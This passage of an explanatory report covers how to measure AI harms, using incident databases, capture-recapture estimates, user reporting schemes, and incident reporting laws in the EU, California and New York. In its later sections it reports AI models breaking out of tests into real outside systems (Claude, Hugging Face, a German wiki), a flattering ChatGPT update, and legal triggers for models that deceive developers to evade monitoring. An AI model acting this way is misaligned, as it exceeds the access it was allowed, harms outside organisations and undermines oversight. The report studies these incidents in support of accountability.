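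The paper also applies OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, although it estimates that OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years. If competitors handled 30% of the conversations in 2025 and still gave bad replies 60% of the time, the overall failure rate for that year would be 41%. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that chatbots that play a character, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with the user, deserve their own estimate.

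They are somewhat reassured that the incident counts also rose between 2024 and 2025. But the large count for 2025 includes OpenAI's statement about suicidal users, which is also the source of the 0.15% figure, so the agreement is partly circular. The failure rate for ChatGPT probably fell in 2025, but the databases provide almost no evidence for that.

### Self-driving cars and three cases without a class

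The method works better for self-driving cars, where regulators collect crash reports. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crashes over an estimated 57 million miles in 2024, and 1,021 crashes over an estimated 187 million miles in 2025. The rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles, and the method gave the mitigating class a weight of 91%.

That weight looks too high, because NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules in June 2025. The change seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, though, because it would have had to eliminate about three-quarters of later reports.

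The mileage is also uncertain. The researchers scaled up Waymo's miles using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. Waymo's share of crash reports matches its share of miles only if it crashes as often per mile as its competitors. Using 68% alone, the rate for 2025 is 7.5 per million miles, and the new rules would need to have removed only a little over a third of later reports to explain the entire fall.

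For three other questions, the researchers concluded that public data could not support a class.

| Question | Recorded harm | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Are AI-assisted attacks causing more data breaches at large financial firms? | Breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, but rose from 927 to 1,300 in the whole sector | The firm's size in about 70% of breaches, and the number of failed attacks |
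| Are facial recognition errors causing more wrongful arrests? | 6 in 2022 and 15 to 71 in 2024, from six database entries in each year | The number of searches by state and local police |
| Are more people losing money to investment scams that use deepfakes? | 13 to 1,101 in 2024 and 23 to 970,166 in 2025 | The number of people the scammers approached |

(The paper's main text also describes a case on voice-clone fraud as classifiable, but the appendix it cites for this covers deepfake investment scams.)

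An ordinary count could have produced an alarming headline in each of these three cases, so the method's option of giving no answer is a real strength. Two of the three involve deliberate attacks, which are especially hard to measure because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported.

The researchers also note that the method compares only two periods, so it can't detect a problem that appears and disappears within one of them. The faulty ChatGPT update of April 2025 lasted only days and would not show up in an annual estimate. For harms that are very common or very private, they recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

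### Estimating unseen incidents from two lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many incidents are missing from two lists. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents on the two lists and m is the number on both,

**estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

Suppose one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 300, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the second one's 300 incidents, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is 200 ÷ 0.2, or 1,000. Together the databases list 440 different incidents, so about 560 are missing from both. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 810 to 1,180.

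The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Databases built from the same news violate this assumption. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) examined 9,705 entries from the two databases and a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and found that every entry was based on a public news article.

Suppose 2,000 incidents occur and journalists cover 400 of them. One database includes half of those 400 and the other includes three-quarters, independently of each other. They list 200 and 300 incidents, of which 400 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 150, appear in both. The estimated total is 200 × 300 ÷ 150, or 400, which matches the number of incidents journalists covered and leaves out the other 1,600.

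The estimate in this example may fall below 400, because the 400 incidents won't be equally easy to find. A fatal crash is likely to be in both databases and a minor error in neither, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

Missed matches have the opposite effect. If the databases describe the same event differently and an analyst recognises only 100 of the 150 shared incidents, the estimate rises to 600. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the same three databases into 9,001 incidents and instructed their language model to keep records separate when in doubt. This rule suited their purpose, because wrongly merging two records deletes an incident, but it would inflate a capture-recapture estimate.

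The result could be far off for self-harm. The AI Incident Database had six individual cases for 2025 and the OECD monitor had three. If two cases appeared in both, the estimate would be 6 × 3 ÷ 2, or 9 cases in the whole United States. A credible estimate needs a second list whose entries don't depend on journalists, such as hospital records, insurance claims or reports from users.

### Collecting reports about one system

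Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a scheme in which anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience. The organisation running the scheme would look for patterns in the reports and act on any it found. That organisation could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside group. Dai and colleagues knew of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI.

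Dai and colleagues take as their model the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. A single report of heart inflammation after a COVID-19 vaccination may be a coincidence, but analysis of many reports helped establish that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. They contrast this system with the database of complaints about American banks and lenders, where the regulator passes each complaint to the company for a response. Researchers later found worrying patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from them.

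One hospital system used AI software to write up doctors' appointments. Staff feedback suggested that the software tended to make mistakes about medicines that patients must take on a schedule. A journalist would be unlikely to report any one of these mistakes, and a national database would be unlikely to contain them. The hospital system could warn its staff and ask the developer for a correction.

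Social media sometimes serves as an informal way to report AI incidents. Complaints about ChatGPT's flattery spread quickly in April 2025 because the examples were funny or shocking. Accounts of people who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation appeared on Reddit at about the same time but, according to the paper, led to much less decisive action. A formal reporting scheme wouldn't depend on how entertaining the examples were.

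User reports about a single system also make comparisons easier. Suppose a bank uses a program to decide on loans, and 200 of its 1,000 applicants belong to a minority group. Forty minority applicants (20%) and 40 majority applicants (5%) report unfair treatment. The minority applicants may simply be more willing to complain, but if they are at most twice as likely to report the same treatment, they experienced it at least twice as often. Dai and colleagues describe a statistical test that works this way, using a limit set in advance on how much groups can differ in their willingness to report.

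Such a scheme would still be passive surveillance, with an unknown reporting fraction. Some users may file false reports, and others may never learn that the scheme exists. If a developer ran it, the developer could keep the results secret, while an outside group running it might run out of money. Dai and colleagues see user reports as a supplement to other methods.

Developers' own records could provide a better second list for capture-recapture. A developer could compare the conversations that users reported with those that its software flagged. These two lists would be less dependent on each other than two collections of news stories are, although both would probably miss cases where the chatbot misled a user who didn't notice.

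### What incident databases are good for

A news report can establish that a failure is possible. In March 2026, delivery robots from two companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart, and one of them had reportedly failed to detect the glass. The database entries for these events don't show how often delivery robots crash, but other manufacturers can now test their robots on glass shelters. The entries also help researchers write a case definition, because real events show which details it has to cover.

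The databases also preserve events that would otherwise be hard to find, such as the local reports from Kosovo. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database by type of risk, so that someone planning to buy a hiring program can look up how similar programs have failed. But the explanations often lack detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions a chatbot that insulted minority groups, for which the recorded cause was "distributional bias". A more detailed explanation usually requires the developer's own records.

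Incident databases can also be used to check whether companies disclose AI risks to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that in half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed the relevant type of risk before the incident and did not do so in its next regular filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as malfunctions and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as political disinformation. These percentages depend on which incidents journalists covered. But investors can still ask why a company's filings never mention a kind of harm its system has already caused, even if nobody knows how often that harm occurs.

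## Incident reporting laws for AI in the EU, California and New York

News databases depend on journalists to notice a harm, and developers can keep their own records secret. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents to a government. These laws should give regulators details of failures that few outsiders would otherwise learn about. They are unlikely to produce failure rates, because they cover very few events and don't require companies to report how much people used the system.

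In a 2025 expert report for California, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argued for incident reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned the report after vetoing a broader AI safety bill in 2024. They reasoned that no safety policy can prevent every harm, so governments need evidence of what goes wrong once people use AI. They favoured combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. Agencies could deal with some of the reported problems under existing powers, and the rest would show where new powers are needed. Reports can serve both purposes by giving warning of problems, even if they can't be used to calculate failure rates.

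### Who has to report, and what

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, such as those behind the leading chatbots. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most powerful models.

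| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of systemic-risk models | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches and losses of control, dangerous deception | Similar to California |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
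| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Usage figures required | No | No | No | No |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force on paper, with little effect so far | In force | Starts in January 2027 |

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers events that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. These events are death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

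California's threshold is much higher. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

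A voluntary code of practice for developers fills in the details of Article 55. It sets reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The European Commission has also published a reporting template, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes. Under both the template and the code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

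### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The Article 55 duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The start dates are harder to work out for Article 73 and for Article 72, which requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale.

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules on high-risk AI because the technical standards weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't mention the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73. The entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology laws therefore lists both articles as applying to AI in regulated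 products since 2 August 2026.

The Article 73 reporting duties probably apply to few systems yet, because the EU postponed Section 1, which defines which systems are high-risk. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems sold before the new dates, unless the provider later makes significant changes to their design. On a literal reading, almost no provider has to file an Article 73 report in December 2026.

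The postponement also covers the duty of hospitals, employers and other users of high-risk systems to tell the provider about serious incidents. Providers often learn of failures only from their customers, so the reporting fraction could stay low until that duty applies. For AI medical devices, Article 73 will require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because injuries already fall under the EU's reporting rules for medical devices.

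The Commission released draft guidance on Article 73 for comment in September 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft would require companies to report breaches of fundamental rights only if they occur on a large scale. If a hiring program rejected one applicant because of her ethnicity, the rejection might then go unreported, even though it could be the first sign of a pattern.

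### What each law adds to the reporting identity

All of these laws would give at least the authority that receives the reports one term of the reporting identity, the number of reports. The laws differ in what they reveal about the other terms.

Article 55 and its code help most with the last term, reports of incidents that the product did not cause, because developers have to analyse the cause of each incident. Reports under the code also identify the model involved, which would let the AI Office count incidents by model. Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. That may be enough to start an investigation, but the form has no field for the model's version. New York's law would add another count of similar events.

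None of the laws provides exposure data, such as the number of times a system is used. Article 72 comes closest because it will require providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how their products perform throughout their lifetime. Providers could include the number of uses, but the data would stay in their own files unless an authority asked for them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither Article 72 nor the code prescribes a method for analysing such data.

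The reporting fraction is also unknown, partly because companies have to interpret the case definition themselves. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, discusses a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. OpenAI filed a serious incident report, although nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, and the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. If companies become more cautious, the number of reports could rise even if the number of incidents does not.

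Outsiders can't check whether companies meet the deadlines either. The Commission confirmed that it had received the report on the wiki but did not say when or under which article.

### Too few events for a rate

Under a law that covers only catastrophes, having no reports is the ideal outcome but weak evidence of safety. If California goes five years without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6 catastrophes a year, which is one every 20 months. Dividing by the amount of use would give a rate per unit of use, but the limit would be just as loose relative to the true rate.

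The EU's threshold of serious harm should produce more reports, but there may still be too few to show a trend. An analyst needs about 23 incidents in one period and 46 in a second period with the same amount of use to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the incident rate. If a company's models caused two serious incidents a year at first, each period would have to last more than 11 years, and by then the company would have replaced its models many times.

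Reports of near misses would shorten the wait. If one in 50 break-ins by an AI agent caused serious harm, two serious incidents a year would correspond to 100 break-ins, and 23 break-ins would occur in about three months. Hennis notes that the AI Act doesn't mention near misses, while the code of practice mentions them three times, as something developers should consider when they assess their own risks. The largest developers may therefore already keep records of them. Counts of near misses are less reliable than counts of deaths, because people disagree more about what qualifies as a near miss and are more likely to overlook one.

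A lower threshold for single events would still miss failures that appear only in aggregate, such as those of badly calibrated medical programs. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that each incident is one event with one cause, when harm can also build up from many events or from interactions between AI systems.

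### Reports that are hard to pool

These laws make it difficult to combine reports from several places, which would help if few incidents occur in any one place. Mengesha and colleagues observe that the two kinds of EU report go to different authorities, with no mandate to consolidate or publish them, and that neither state law requires public disclosure. The EU has moved somewhat towards central collection. Under the July 2026 amendment, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the authority in the company's home country.

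California exempts the reports from its public records law, but from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. Figures from such a summary can't simply be added to figures from elsewhere, because the same incident may be reported to more than one authority. Suppose the AI Office announces 6 incidents in a year, California 4 and New York 5. The total could be anywhere from 6, if every incident reported to the two states was also reported to the AI Office, to 15, if no incident was reported to more than one authority. Analysts also couldn't use capture-recapture without knowing which incidents were reported more than once.

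A shared incident number would solve most of this without revealing the company's name. The authorities would also need a common case definition, or at least a record of which definition each report met, because an incident that is serious under EU law may fall far below California's threshold.

### The study that found no evidence of reporting in 82.9% of incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) investigated whether companies do what such laws require. They narrowed 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database to 480 incidents by keeping those from 2020 onwards that were relevant to monitoring after release and removing scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes. They then used software to search the news reports and other data on each incident for signs that the company had met nine duties from the AI Act, the EU's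 data protection law and a voluntary American framework.

For Article 73, the software combined a marker of severity with evidence of a formal incident report. It found no such evidence in 82.9% of the incidents to which the article applied under the study's criteria.

The 82.9% figure reflects news coverage more than compliance. A company's report to a regulator is normally confidential, and a journalist writing about a wrongful arrest may not know or care whether the company filed one. The study would have found the same figure if companies had reported every incident but news coverage had mentioned the reports for only 17.1% of them.

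Most of the companies had no duty to report. Article 73 could not have applied before August 2026, and the study appeared in May. The database also covers incidents worldwide, many involving systems that nobody sold in the EU. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't establish legal breaches, but they still describe the 82.9% as non-compliance. For the data protection law, by contrast, they mostly treat missing information as "insufficient evidence".

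The study's software classed 21 of the 24 incidents that companies' own monitoring had detected (87.5%) as at least partly compliant with the monitoring duty in Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders had detected. But one of the two signs it used to judge monitoring was how the incident came to light, so incidents that a company had detected itself were almost certain to score well. The comparison therefore can't show that better monitoring makes companies more likely to follow the rules.

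The study is more useful as a measure of what the public can see than as a test of compliance. People who rely on news reports would rarely learn whether a company had told a regulator about an incident. A better test of compliance would be for the regulator to check what fraction of the incidents in hospital or court records companies had reported to it.

### Anthropic's disclosures as a test of the laws

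Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment.

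Calculating a rate from the four incidents requires the number of test runs that Anthropic searched. If the search covered 10,000 runs, the rate would be 4 per 10,000, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 10. If it covered a million, the rate would be a hundred times lower. News coverage has mostly counted the organisations affected. For example, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions three outside organisations that a Claude model entered.

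Even the total number of runs could be the wrong exposure, because a model in a properly sealed test can't break into a real company. If Anthropic had searched a million runs but only 200 had an accidental internet connection, the failure rate in those 200 would be 2%, with an interval of about 0.5% to 5%. A company that wanted to know how its models behave when a safeguard fails would need that rate rather than the rate across all million runs.

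It is doubtful that any of the laws required Anthropic to report these incidents.

- **New York:** the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect.
- **California:** SB 53 was in force, but Anthropic's account mentions no deaths or injuries, and the break-ins fell far short of a catastrophe. Since Anthropic found no concealment, the trigger for deceiving the developer probably didn't apply either.
- **EU:** Article 55 was in force, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers tests inside a company.

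The European dispute is over the Act's definitions. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, argues that the duties begin when a company places a model on the market, which leaves a gap for models still in testing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, discuss a similar case from July, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into part of the AI platform Hugging Face. They conclude that OpenAI had to report it, but that future incidents of this kind may fall outside the law. Whether Anthropic had to report may depend on which models were already on the EU market, and on whether entering another company's systems counts as serious harm.

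According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. A regulator with investigative powers can therefore obtain the number of test runs and the model versions even if the reporting rules don't require them. But it has to know about an incident first, and in this case the companies had chosen to disclose.

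### Narrow laws or more data

Keeping the laws narrow has advantages. Reporting takes time when a company's engineers should be fixing the problem. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes an extensive template, short deadlines and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. If the law also covered minor faults, companies might report everything to avoid those fines, and a small office could overlook a serious incident among the reports.

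Confidentiality can also make reports more candid. A company that expects its report to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit has reason to write as little as possible. Confidentiality also matters for security, since a public description of a flaw could help others exploit it. OpenAI's report on the wiki suggests that a company will sometimes report an incident it could have argued was too minor, though public attention may have influenced that decision as much as the protections in the code.

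Regulators can also learn a lot from a single event, and for this purpose one thorough investigation is more useful than many brief reports. Every other developer can now check for the misconfiguration behind the Anthropic incidents, whatever the failure rate. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) similarly cites the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that companies need stronger duties to share information.

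Adding usage data and version identifiers would preserve most of these advantages. Suppose a developer reports four serious incidents with each of two versions of its model, but customers gave version A 50 million tasks and version B only 5 million. The rates are then 0.08 and 0.8 incidents per million tasks. If the versions were equally safe, B would have four or more of the eight incidents less than 1% of the time. A regulator would want to investigate version B, but it could see the problem only if it knew which version was involved in each incident and how many tasks each version was given.

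Developers could supply these usage figures from their logs with little effort. Those that consider usage a commercial secret could report it to the regulator in confidence, as they do with incidents. Under EU law, the Commission can already consider a model's number of users when it decides whether the model poses systemic risk. The EU also requires online platforms to publish their average monthly users every six months.

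Monthly users would be too crude a measure for most failures because one person may ask a chatbot for a recipe while another leaves an agent running all night. Developers and regulators would need to agree on units such as conversations, completed tasks or hours of agent activity. Developers also can't count uses of a model that customers download and run themselves, so they could report only the number of downloads or an estimate of use.

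These additions would make a rate possible only for reasonably common events. Regulators would therefore also have to collect combined counts of less serious failures and near misses, perhaps once a quarter, while keeping full reports for serious incidents. The EU could try this with high-risk systems, because the Commission must publish guidance and a template for companies' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The template will be voluntary, but it could include fields for the version, the amount of use and the number of failures found in a random sample.
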